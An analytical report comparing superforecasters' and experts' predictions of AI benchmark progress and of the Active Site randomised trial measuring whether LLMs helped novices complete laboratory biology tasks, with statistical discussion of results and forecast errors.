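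Nobody knows how much higher VCT scores can go. If some of the official answers are wrong or open to dispute, a model that answered every question correctly would still score below 100%. SecureBio raised this problem in 2025 and asked how to measure progress once expert opinion is no longer a reliable guide. Further gains may partly reflect models getting better at predicting what experts would agree on, which isn't always correct.

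In July 2026 SecureBio released a second version of the test with 279 questions, 107 of them without images. Experts averaged 21.1% on those 107, close to the result on the first version. The AI company Reflection ran thirteen open-weight models on the same 107 questions. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's filters. GLM-5.2 scored highest, at 56.4%, and Reflection's own model, Beam, scored 52% (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). These results aren't directly comparable with those of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which took the first version with its images.

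Reflection also used a related SecureBio test on laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens. A score of 31% on that test beats the median expert, and all thirteen models scored at least 48%.

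## Do both groups underpredict AI progress in general?

Both groups have repeatedly underestimated AI's test scores, and in the 2022 tournament the superforecasters underestimated them more. In surveys since 2025 the two groups have mostly agreed, and on a few questions the superforecasters expect faster progress than the experts. Some forecasts about AI have been too high, mostly on measures other than test scores. The underestimate on the VCT therefore fits a pattern of underestimating test scores, but there is much less evidence that either group underestimates AI progress in general.

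### AI results in the XPT

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* highlights four AI results and gives the probability each group had assigned to each. Three are scores on benchmarks: MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems; MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level; and QuALITY, a test of understanding long passages. The fourth is a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025.

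| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave QuALITY nearly an even chance, so that one hardly counts as a mistake. Both groups were badly wrong about the Olympiad.

If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' probabilities over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. But a few generations of similar models produced all four. If they count as a single result, the ratio is only about 3 to 1, which is weak evidence that AI experts forecast AI better.

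The experts may also have done better on AI because specialists tend to be optimistic about their own field's technology and AI happened to progress quickly, rather than because they knew more about it. On climate technology, experts again expected faster progress than superforecasters did, but there their forecasts were less accurate. The median expert thought that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster said $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

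Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Generalist forecasters and domain experts therefore both had forecasting skill, even though their AI forecasts were inaccurate.

### Why accuracy didn't predict views on long-term risk

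Participants who did well on these questions were no more likely than others to give high or low estimates of existential risk. This is less surprising given that many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Someone who expects a catastrophe in 2070 and someone who expects none can both predict an uneventful 2024, and both will score well. Individual forecasters did not beat an algorithm that assumed nothing would change, though that algorithm is not useful for forecasting 2100.

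The overall score also combines subjects such as AI, where expecting fast technological change made forecasts more accurate, and climate, where it made them less accurate. If people who expect fast change also give higher estimates of AI risk, these effects would partly cancel out in their overall scores. Accuracy on the AI questions alone would be more relevant to AI risk, but there are so few of them that luck would matter a lot.

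People can also agree about next year's test scores and disagree about what those scores will lead to. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people, most with some professional or academic experience in AI. Half of them expected machines that outperform people at every task by 2030. This half was about as accurate on the 2025 questions as those who expected such machines later. Epoch AI points out that someone may predict rapid gains on benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) but still expect AI to take decades to reach that level, because they think benchmark gains are weak evidence of progress toward it.

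The next large set of XPT questions resolves in 2030, and the groups' forecasts differ more clearly on some of them. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, while experts gave 9%. The groups barely differ on health, with both expecting about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by then.

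### Forecasts since 2025

FRI now collects monthly forecasts from over 330 experts and 60 superforecasters through LEAP, the panel described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). LEAP also surveys members of the public. Its experts include economists and policy specialists, so they aren't directly comparable with the XPT's AI experts.

In late 2025, LEAP asked for forecasts of the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the experts' median forecast for the end of 2030, soon after the survey closed.

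This looks worse for the experts than it is. A reader of FRI's post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. When FRI asked the question, the four leading models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. If the problems are independent, a model with a 14% chance of solving each one would solve five or more about 5% of the time. The chance that at least one model does so rises with the number of models tested. Luck probably doesn't explain the whole miss, but the gap between the 2026 forecast and the result is only about three problems.

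LEAP's forecasts of time horizons use a better measure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the longest software tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, measuring length by the time a human expert would need. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, LEAP asked forecasters to predict the longest horizon at 80% success by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

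Both groups had predicted slightly more than one doubling in eight months, and AI made nearly all of that gain in under three weeks. A few respondents may have seen the result before answering, since the survey stayed open until 11 May. But METR's record jumps whenever METR adds a strong model, so the trend may be slower than those three weeks suggest. As with the VCT dates, an early check could only show that the forecasts were too low.

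### Where the groups agree

The median answers to several LEAP questions are close together.

| LEAP question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% horizon by end of 2026 | 3.5 hours | 3.4 hours |
| First 80% horizon of at least 8 hours | 2028 | 2030 |
| AI beats the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench | 2028 | 2030 |
| AI solves or substantially helps solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030 | 20.5% | 20.4% |
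| Capacity of very large data centres by end of 2030 | 86 GW | 92 GW |
| Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, if this happens before 2100 | 2047 | 2050 |

When the groups disagreed in the first few surveys, experts tended to expect more progress than superforecasters, but this pattern has become less consistent. FRI twice asked how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where level 7 is "technology of the decade" and level 8 is "technology of the century". Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which roughly halved the gap. These averages include only people who answered both times, so changes in who took part can't explain the movement.

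However, people who predict an earlier date aren't always more confident in AI. ForecastBench compares AI systems' forecasts with forecasts that superforecasters made in 2024. Good Judgment reports that many people who expected AI to win soon also thought the test's design favoured it. The test includes many questions on weather, sport and financial data. FRI also tests several AI systems every two weeks, so one might eventually pass by chance.

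Even the superforecasters' forecast of 2028 may prove too late. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI systems scored about the same as the superforecasters, though not clearly higher. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human score dates from a single exercise two years earlier. FRI concedes that the comparison gets less reliable over time and has planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Until that round is complete, the result is too uncertain to count the 2028 forecast as another error.

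### Did caution make the forecasts too low?

Superforecasters often start with the "outside view", which means looking at how similar cases went in the past before considering what is special about the present one. This could make them slow to predict a sudden change. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, who also works on LEAP, explains how he forecast the share of US ride-hailing trips that driverless cars will provide. He started from the share in late 2024, 0.27%, and assumed it would double every year, reaching 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030.

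The median expert forecast was 7.3% for 2027, which would require the share to triple every year. Mayland thinks his forecast was lower because he gave more weight to regulation and physical barriers. He compares AI to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly, because new capabilities take time to spread. That caution seems reasonable for cars, which need factories and permits, but a forecaster who applied it to MATH would have guessed too low, because test scores don't depend on either.

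The outside view doesn't always produce low forecasts, though. On the Millennium Prize question, Mayland put the chance at 40% by 2030, about twice either group's median. He took into account a statement by Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, that the company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. He gave only 2% for 2027 because the institute that awards the prize waits at least two years after a solution is published. A low forecast can therefore reflect a rule like this rather than low expectations of AI.

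The result also depends on the past data a forecaster uses. Before July 2022, AI had scored no more than about 7% on MATH, so past scores gave little indication of the gains that followed. By 2026, METR's time horizons had a clear upward trend, and anyone who extended it would have predicted large gains. This may be why superforecasters predicted less AI progress than experts did in 2022 but slightly longer horizons than experts did in 2026. Watching AI improve for four years could also explain the change.

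Some forecasters guessed too low because they didn't use the trend in past scores. In the 2025 survey, the median forecast for Cybench, a set of tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions, was 62%, and the best model scored 82%. Epoch AI read the few dozen written explanations and found that some people argued the test was hard but didn't extrapolate from its past scores. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because these might attract scrutiny. Across all subjects in the XPT, a simple algorithm that extended current trends did at least as well as individual forecasters, whether generalists or domain experts.

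### Did they have old information?

Out-of-date information clearly explains one large error. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Jacob Steinhardt (2023), a Berkeley professor who ran his own forecasting contest on AI benchmarks, compared the XPT's early and late forecasts for MATH. The superforecasters at first gave only a 5% chance that AI would score above 55% in 2024. In July 2022, around the time those forecasts were due, the model Minerva raised the best score from 7% to 50%. By June 2023 the best score was 69.6%. The experts' first forecasts were much higher, possibly just because more of them had heard about Minerva in time.

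The superforecasters had raised their forecasts by October, but probably not by enough. They had put only a 5% chance on the 2024 scores for MATH and MMLU exceeding certain levels. In August 2023, users of the forecasting website Metaculus put the chances of exceeding those levels at 25% for MATH and 50% for MMLU. For the levels to which the experts had given a 5% chance, the Metaculus figures were 15% and 30%. These differences are partly hindsight, because Metaculus users had an extra year of evidence, but the superforecasters already knew about Minerva in October.

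At least one XPT participant also cited an earlier forecasting error as a reason not to underestimate progress again. Forecasters in Steinhardt's contest had predicted that the best score on MATH would be 12.7% by mid-2022, but it was 50.3%. The groups as a whole didn't make enough use of information about such errors.

The 2025 survey allows a rough estimate of how much an outdated starting figure contributes to forecast error. It gave respondents a figure of $4.7 billion for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, based partly on data from August 2024. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was $16 billion, or 3.4 times as much. The true starting figure was about $6.4 billion, and applying the same growth to it would have given a forecast of nearly $22 billion. Actual revenue was $30.4 billion. Correcting the starting figure would therefore have removed about 40%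 of the error, and the rest came from underestimating growth.

### Did the choice of questions make progress look surprising?

Survey designers want benchmarks that models can't yet pass but might soon. Developers also compete for high scores on the best-known benchmarks, so questions about them may focus on the areas where AI improves fastest. If so, forecasts of other measures should underestimate progress less, or even overestimate it.

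Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, checked 69 resolved questions from a set that the funder Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. Pooling all the questions, he found no evidence that forecasters were biased in either direction. They underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, though this could be chance.

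These results have weaknesses. Some of the computing questions were about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations and have little to do with AI. Publication counts over a few months may depend on when conference deadlines fall. Most of the questions also resolved before or shortly after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the overestimates may be specific to a period when AI had less effect on the economy.

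The 2025 survey is more recent and also gave mixed results:

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
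| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

People who follow AI closely and expect it to advance quickly can evidently predict some benchmarks well a year ahead. Their forecast of 88% for SWE-bench Verified was too high. Some of them reasoned that scores usually climb fast until a test is nearly solved. The forecast was slightly above 87%, the share of problems that could be solved by at least one of the models Epoch AI had run.

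Revenue is the clearest evidence that the choice of benchmarks doesn't explain all of the underprediction, because the same optimistic group underestimated it by nearly half. The XPT's forecasts of spending on AI training may be another example. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares participants' forecasts of growth in this spending with the rate that Epoch AI used in a model of AI progress. Superforecasters expected spending to grow by 6.4% to 11% a year and experts by 5.7% to 19.5%, while Epoch AI's range was 34% to 91.4%. Epoch AI's range is itself an estimate, so the gap doesn't establish that the participants were wrong.

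One question in the 2025 survey, at least partly about biology, asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats from "medium" to "high". The median forecast was 30%, and OpenAI did raise the rating. Many respondents had doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help. For non-experts, OpenAI's threshold for "high" was help that would let anyone with basic training in a relevant field, such as an introductory biology course, create such a threat. Epoch AI takes the higher rating as a sign that the respondents were wrong, but the rating is OpenAI's judgement of its own models.

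## How well did they predict what novices with AI could do in a laboratory?

All the groups expected novices to do better than they did, with or without AI. The median forecaster thought that 12% of novices would complete three core laboratory tasks using the internet alone, and that 27% would do so with LLMs as well. In the Active Site trial, 6.6% succeeded with the internet alone and 5.2% with LLMs as well. Superforecasters came closest, mainly because they expected few novices to succeed. The trial was too small to show who best predicted how much AI would help, and on one measure the virologists were closer than the superforecasters.

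### The trial

Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. It recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant methods. About four in five were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, which means many already knew some biology. They were paid hourly and worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

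An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use LLMs and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The LLM group could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These included o3, which had already outscored most virologists on the VCT, and later GPT-5, which was released during the trial. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, so those classifiers can't explain the result. Firewalls blocked the internet group's access to AI tools. Four of its members later admitted to using AI occasionally, but excluding those four didn't change any conclusion.

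The three core tasks were cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Together they model making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the organisers used a harmless virus and kept the tasks separate. The study also included a warm-up task, micropipetting, and an RNA measurement task. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. Scientists judged the results without knowing which group a sample came from. The main measure, which Active Site registered in advance, was the share of each group that completed all three core tasks.

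Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls this the largest and longest in-person randomised trial on AI and biology, but the trial covers only part of what an attacker would have to do. The organisers supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, and they simplified some tasks. The trial also didn't test novices who use AI to plan the work and have trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) describes that case as relatively unexplored.

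### Four completers against five

Four of the 77 people with LLMs completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. Two more successes in the LLM group would have put it ahead.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a ratio of 0.79 between the success rates with and without AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Roughly speaking, the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI raising it to more than two and a half times what it would have been. If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would occur about 76% of the time (p = 0.759).

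Active Site had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the LLM group to finish. With about 75 people in each group, the trial would have had a 90% chance of detecting that difference. Because so few people finished, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Doubling the odds would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, so AI could have nearly doubled the number of novices who finished, and a trial like this would have missed it almost two times in three.

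The trial gives a useful estimate of how often novices succeed, even though its comparison between the groups is weak. The usual 95% interval is about 2% to 13% for four successes out of 77, and about 3% to 14% for five out of 76. A forecast that 40% of the LLM group would finish was therefore clearly wrong.

Dropouts don't explain the low success rates. Active Site counted as failures 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions. But 64 people in each group attended nearly everything, and even if all the successes were theirs, the rates would be only 6.3% with LLMs and 7.8% without. The organisers also lowered the pass mark for virus production after the trial, before they knew who had been in which group. This could have raised the success rates but not lowered them, so the forecasts would have looked no better, and possibly worse, under the original pass mark.

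### Results on the separate tasks

More people passed the individual tasks, which makes those comparisons somewhat more informative.

| Task | With LLMs | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The LLM group did better on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in cell culture, where it also succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in cell culture success rates just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant, with 80% of the LLM group succeeding against 63% of the other group (p = 0.025). But the researchers tested four tasks without adjusting for the number of tests. If AI had no effect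 on any of them and the tests were independent, at least one would have a p-value of 0.025 or lower about 10% of the time.

The LLM group did better on two of the three core tasks, but fewer of its members completed all three. Nobody could attempt virus production before passing cell culture, so anyone who succeeded at both cloning and virus production had completed all three. With LLMs, 12 people succeeded at cloning and 14 at virus production, but only four did both. Without LLMs, 14 succeeded at cloning and nine at virus production, and five did both. The main result therefore depended on how many of the few people who succeeded at cloning also happened to succeed at virus production.

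Active Site also broke the tasks into smaller steps, and the LLM group was ahead on 21 of 22. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the steps aren't independent. Someone who gets far into a task counts as a success at every step along the way, so a few capable people can put their group ahead at all of them. A better analysis in the same paper counts each person once per task, by the furthest step they reached. It puts the probability that AI helped people get further at 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

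The researchers then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that LLMs multiply the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Under the model, there is an 85.5% chance that the effect is positive. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered in advance. The 1.42 figure applies to a single task, and cubing it does not give the effect on the whole sequence. For the three core tasks together, the model's estimate is 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35.

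A modest benefit from AI is therefore more likely than none, and a very large one is unlikely. The trial doesn't show that AI was useless to novices, although its headline figures can give that impression.

### What the forecasters expected

Active Site approached FRI in August 2025, while the trial was running. Parry and colleagues then asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the result before anyone had seen it. Respondents had to judge how well novices would do in a laboratory and how much the trial's AI models would help them. Those models already existed, so this question, unlike the one about the VCT, didn't require predicting how fast AI would improve.

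The table shows each group's median forecasts, the ratio between them, and the rates Active Site assumed when it planned the trial.

| | Internet only | With LLMs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All domain experts | 20% | 40% | 2.0 |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Active Site's planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
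| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists.

Five of the 76 people in the internet group succeeded. The superforecasters' median forecast was equivalent to about six successes, and the virologists' to 23. In the LLM group, four people succeeded, while the superforecasters' median was equivalent to about 12 successes and the virologists' to 31.

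The superforecasters were nearly right about novices working without AI but wrong about novices working with it. Chance is unlikely to explain this error. If each person in the LLM group had a 16% chance of finishing, the probability of four or fewer finishing would be only about 0.4%.

Active Site's planning assumption was almost identical to the domain experts' median. The organisers had consulted experts and run pilot tests, so their assumption wasn't independent of expert opinion, but they made the same error despite knowing the trial in detail. They were nearly right about cell culture without AI, assuming that 53% would succeed when 55% did. They were furthest off on cloning, where they assumed that 58.5% would succeed without LLMs and 85.5% with them. This was the only task on which the LLM group did worse than the group without LLMs.

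Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants with LLMs came to think that the models helped them less, while those without LLMs became more convinced that the models would have helped. The participants who had only imagined using the models ended up more optimistic about them, as the forecasters had been, though this is one small comparison.

### Did the superforecasters do better?

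Their medians were closer to the result, but 30 superforecasters and 47 experts may be too few to show a real difference between the two kinds of forecaster.

Parry and colleagues ran four significance tests, and none of them reached the usual threshold of 0.05:

| Comparison | Medians | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters and all experts, internet only | 8.2% and 20% | 0.727 |
| Superforecasters and all experts, with LLMs | 16.2% and 40% | 0.239 |
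| Virologists and everyone else, internet only | 30% and 10% | 0.179 |
| Virologists and everyone else, with LLMs | 40% and 20% | 0.065 |

The p-value in the first row is very high even though one median is more than twice the other, because the p-values come from t-tests, which compare means. A few superforecasters who gave very high answers would have pulled their group's mean up towards the experts' without moving its median. The tests are therefore weak evidence of whether the medians differ. A test based on ranks would have suited the question better.

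FRI also used a bootstrap, which means repeatedly drawing random samples from the respondents to see whether a pattern holds. In more than 75% of these samples, the superforecasters had the lowest medians for both groups of novices, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. Parry and colleagues call this ordering robust. That's a little generous, since the order could have differed in almost a quarter of the samples, but the result suggests that the ranking isn't entirely due to chance.

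The list of the most accurate individuals is better evidence. FRI scored everyone on 12 questions about the trial and identified the top 15, about a fifth of the sample. Ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none were virologists. If accuracy were unrelated to group, the top 15 would contain on average about six superforecasters, six biosecurity experts and three virologists. Ten or more superforecasters would appear by chance about 1.6% of the time, and no virologists about 1.5% of the time.

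Those figures overstate the case somewhat. The cut-off at 15 was arbitrary, as Parry and colleagues acknowledge, though they also tried others. The scoring rule also rewards people for giving ranges of a sensible width, which superforecasters have practised and most virologists haven't. That is a forecasting skill, which is different from knowing more about novices in laboratories. Even so, two thirds of the superforecasters didn't make the list.

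The larger problem is that all 12 questions were about one trial, in which novices did badly, so anyone who tended to give low numbers would have scored well. The superforecasters had also given lower numbers than the experts on the 2022 questions about AI benchmarks, where this made them less accurate. If a quarter of the LLM group had finished, the superforecasters' median would have been too low, and the biosecurity experts might well have been more accurate. Parry and colleagues say that forecasting skill may help more than subject knowledge in predicting trials like this one, but that a single noisy result can't settle the question.

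### Judging novices or judging AI?

A forecast for the LLM group depends on how many novices would succeed without AI and how much AI would change that number. Virologists and superforecasters differed mostly on the first. Virologists expected nearly four times as many novices to succeed without AI as superforecasters did.

The virologists came closer to predicting how much LLMs would change the success rate. Their medians imply a rise of a third, while the superforecasters' imply a doubling, and the observed rate didn't rise. If both groups had known in advance that 6.6% of novices would succeed without AI, and had kept the same ratios, the superforecasters would have predicted about 13% for the LLM group and the virologists about 9%. The result was 5.2%, so the superforecasters' advantage would have disappeared.

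Measured in percentage points, however, the superforecasters were slightly more accurate. They expected a gain of eight points, and the virologists expected ten. But points are hard to compare when the starting levels are so far apart, because a gain of eight points doubles a success rate of 8% and raises one of 30% by only about a quarter. Comparing odds avoids some of this problem, and by that measure the virologists were again more accurate. Their forecasts imply that AI would multiply the odds of success by about 1.6, while the superforecasters' imply about 2.2.

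The median for all 47 experts went from 20% to 40%, the same doubling that the superforecasters predicted, so the virologists' lower ratio isn't typical of the experts as a whole. Ratios of medians are only a rough guide to what individuals believed.

The trial can't show which ratio was right, because every ratio that these forecasts imply, from 1.3 to 2.3, lies inside the interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The virologists' figure is almost identical to the pooled model's estimate of 1.32 for the core tasks, but that estimate is so uncertain that the match means little. Even if the superforecasters' forecasts of 8% and 16% had been exactly right, a trial of this size would more likely than not have found no significant effect.

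The survey does show that the virologists misjudged something close to their own work. They know how experiments fail, yet they greatly overestimated how many beginners would complete three of the basic tasks in eight weeks. The superforecasters had less relevant knowledge but made a much better estimate. This is evidence that generalists can judge human performance in an unfamiliar field, but it does little to show that they understand AI better than specialists do.

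Luca Righetti, who worked on both the trial and FRI's 2025 study, writes for METR (2026) that the ability of novices had been a major point of disagreement and that the trial helped establish a baseline for novices without AI. Future forecasters will start from that baseline, which removes most of the difference between the superforecasters and the virologists this time. A repeat trial would therefore better test who can predict the effect of AI.

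### Forecasts for the next trial

In the follow-up survey, after respondents had learned the result, Parry and colleagues asked what would happen if Active Site repeated the trial with newer models. The median forecast for the LLM group was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Most respondents lowered their forecasts for future trials after learning the result, but the median estimate of outbreak risk fell only slightly.

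The 2026 forecast is very close to the 2025 result. The forecast of 7% amounts to between five and six successes in a group of 77, one or two more than in 2025. Respondents also agreed closely, with the middle half of their answers running from 6% to 7.5%. Five successes is the only possible result in that range, but a group of 77 would produce exactly five only about 18% of the time, even if the true long-run rate were exactly 7%. The narrow range shows how much respondents agreed and doesn't mean that anyone could predict a single trial so precisely.

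The forecasters may also have trusted the first result too much. Four successes out of 77 could easily come from a true rate of 3% or 10%, and AI has improved since the summer of 2025. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, report that the trial's models made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and they think future studies could find a larger benefit. If so, forecasters who overestimated AI's effect in 2025 may underestimate it next time. Their 2030 forecast of 11% implies only slow improvement, and many of the same kinds of people expected AI progress on the VCT years later than it happened.

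No one seems to have published a repeat of the trial by early November 2026, when Rodriguez and colleagues published their analysis. Active Site has said it is committed to repeating the study, and Righetti suggests running such trials about every six months. The first one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, during which developers launched four leading models. Righetti thinks finding good staff is a bigger obstacle than money, since most of the cost is fixed and adding another model is fairly cheap.

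A repeat trial of the same size, with about 75 people in each group, could show whether AI had become much more useful. It would usually detect a gain of 15 percentage points, which Righetti gives as an example of a larger effect. It couldn't test the forecasts for 2026 or 2030, because the predicted changes are too small. Active Site would need roughly 500 novices in each group to have an 80% chance of telling a success rate of 11% from one of 6.6%.

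## Why were forecasts too low for a written test and too high for laboratory work?

A forecaster could make both errors by underestimating models and overestimating novices. The VCT measures what a model can answer, while the Active Site trial measured what a novice could do with the answers. In the trial's cloning task, many novices with LLMs worked from plans that could not have succeeded, and others had a workable plan but still failed.

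The person who writes a VCT question has years of laboratory experience and has already noticed that an experiment went wrong, chosen the details that matter and listed some possible answers. The test covers only the model's answer, while a novice in a laboratory also has to notice the problem, describe it to the model, judge the reply and carry out its advice by hand.

All-or-nothing scoring made both errors larger. A VCT question requires a model to judge every statement correctly, and the trial required novices to complete all three core tasks, so small differences on each part compound. As Active Site points out, the chance of completing all three tasks is the product of the chances on each. If the tasks were independent and equally hard, the median forecast of 27% would imply a 65% chance of passing each one, and the actual 5.2% would imply 37%. An error of less than a factor of two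 on each task would then become a fivefold error overall. The scoring helps explain the size of the errors, but not why they went in opposite directions.

### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* tested whether LLMs helped novices with tasks that involved no laboratory work. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered written questions over two months, alternating between LLM access and the internet alone. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer computing task each, either with or without LLMs. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with LLM access could use several models, including o3, which was also available in the Active Site trial.

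The study reports that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure is an odds ratio, so it somewhat overstates the gain. Accuracy was about 5% without LLMs and just over 17% with them. The equivalent odds ratios for the five tasks in the Active Site trial range from about 0.8 to 1.8. Each is uncertain, but all five are below the lower limit of the computer study's interval, so LLMs probably helped novices less in the laboratory.

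Novices with LLMs also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The table shows two of those three and the one the experts won. The experts could use the internet but not LLMs.

| Test | Novices with LLMs | Experts | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 27.7% | 22.2% | 43.8% (o3) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% |

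The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so some of the novices' lead may come from having more time. SecureBio describes the test that the experts won as covering methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs. That test is probably the closest of the three to the trial's cloning task.

Models alone often did better than novices using them. Novices scored 5.1% on the VCT without LLMs. Using LLMs raised their score by a little over half of what they would have gained by matching o3's score in SecureBio's earlier testing. This estimate is rough because it is based on ten people who also used other models.

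One reason may be that participants trusted the models too little. About 83% tried to check what the models told them, and those who deferred more tended to score higher. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, on which novices with LLMs scored 27.8%, compared with 21.1% for the best model alone. The researchers think working back and forth with a model helped here. But a few participants had found the exam's questions online, so this is weak evidence that novices improve on what a model can do alone.

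LLMs gave no benefit on the long-form virology questions, possibly because the researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper, which left little for an LLM to add. The researchers also left out part of the instructions by mistake, so this result is less reliable than the others.

Participants were overconfident with or without LLMs. When those with LLMs said they were 100% sure of an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time. A confident wrong answer loses a point on a written test, but in a laboratory it could lead to days spent on an experiment that can't work.

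### Wrong advice in the laboratory

Joe Torres, one of the scientists who ran the Active Site trial, told the Hindustan Times that LLMs often produced answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". The trial's paper, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, reports that the models frequently did this in molecular cloning, where they suggested incorrect DNA sequences and reagents. Novices with LLMs requested their first materials sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to request the right ones.

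Even this made the novices' choices look better than they were. The trial counted a request as correct if it included the right pieces of DNA, even when the participant had also asked for several wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and the think tank RAND, went through the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to find out what people had actually used in their last attempt. Their counts for the 77 people with LLMs can be arranged as follows:

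| Outcome of the cloning task | People |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong pieces of DNA | 27 |
| Used the right pieces with the wrong method | 4 |
| Used the right pieces and method but failed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Under the original count, 56 people requested the right materials and 12 of them (21%) succeeded, which made bench work look like the main obstacle. Under the new count, 31 of the 48 people who requested materials and failed had a plan that would have failed even if an expert had carried it out. That leaves 29 people who could have succeeded, so the success rate at the bench could be as high as 41%. Choosing the DNA is also entirely computer work, where LLMs should be most useful.

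The forecasts would have been too high even if participants had planned better. Suppose all 60 people who requested materials had used the right pieces and method, and 41% of them had succeeded. About 25 people would have completed the cloning task. In the trial, a third of those who completed it went on to complete all three core tasks, and a third of 25 is about eight people, or 11% of the LLM group. That is closer to the superforecasters' forecast of 16%, but well below the overall median forecast of 27%. Even 11% may be too high, because the people who chose the right DNA may also have been better at laboratory work.

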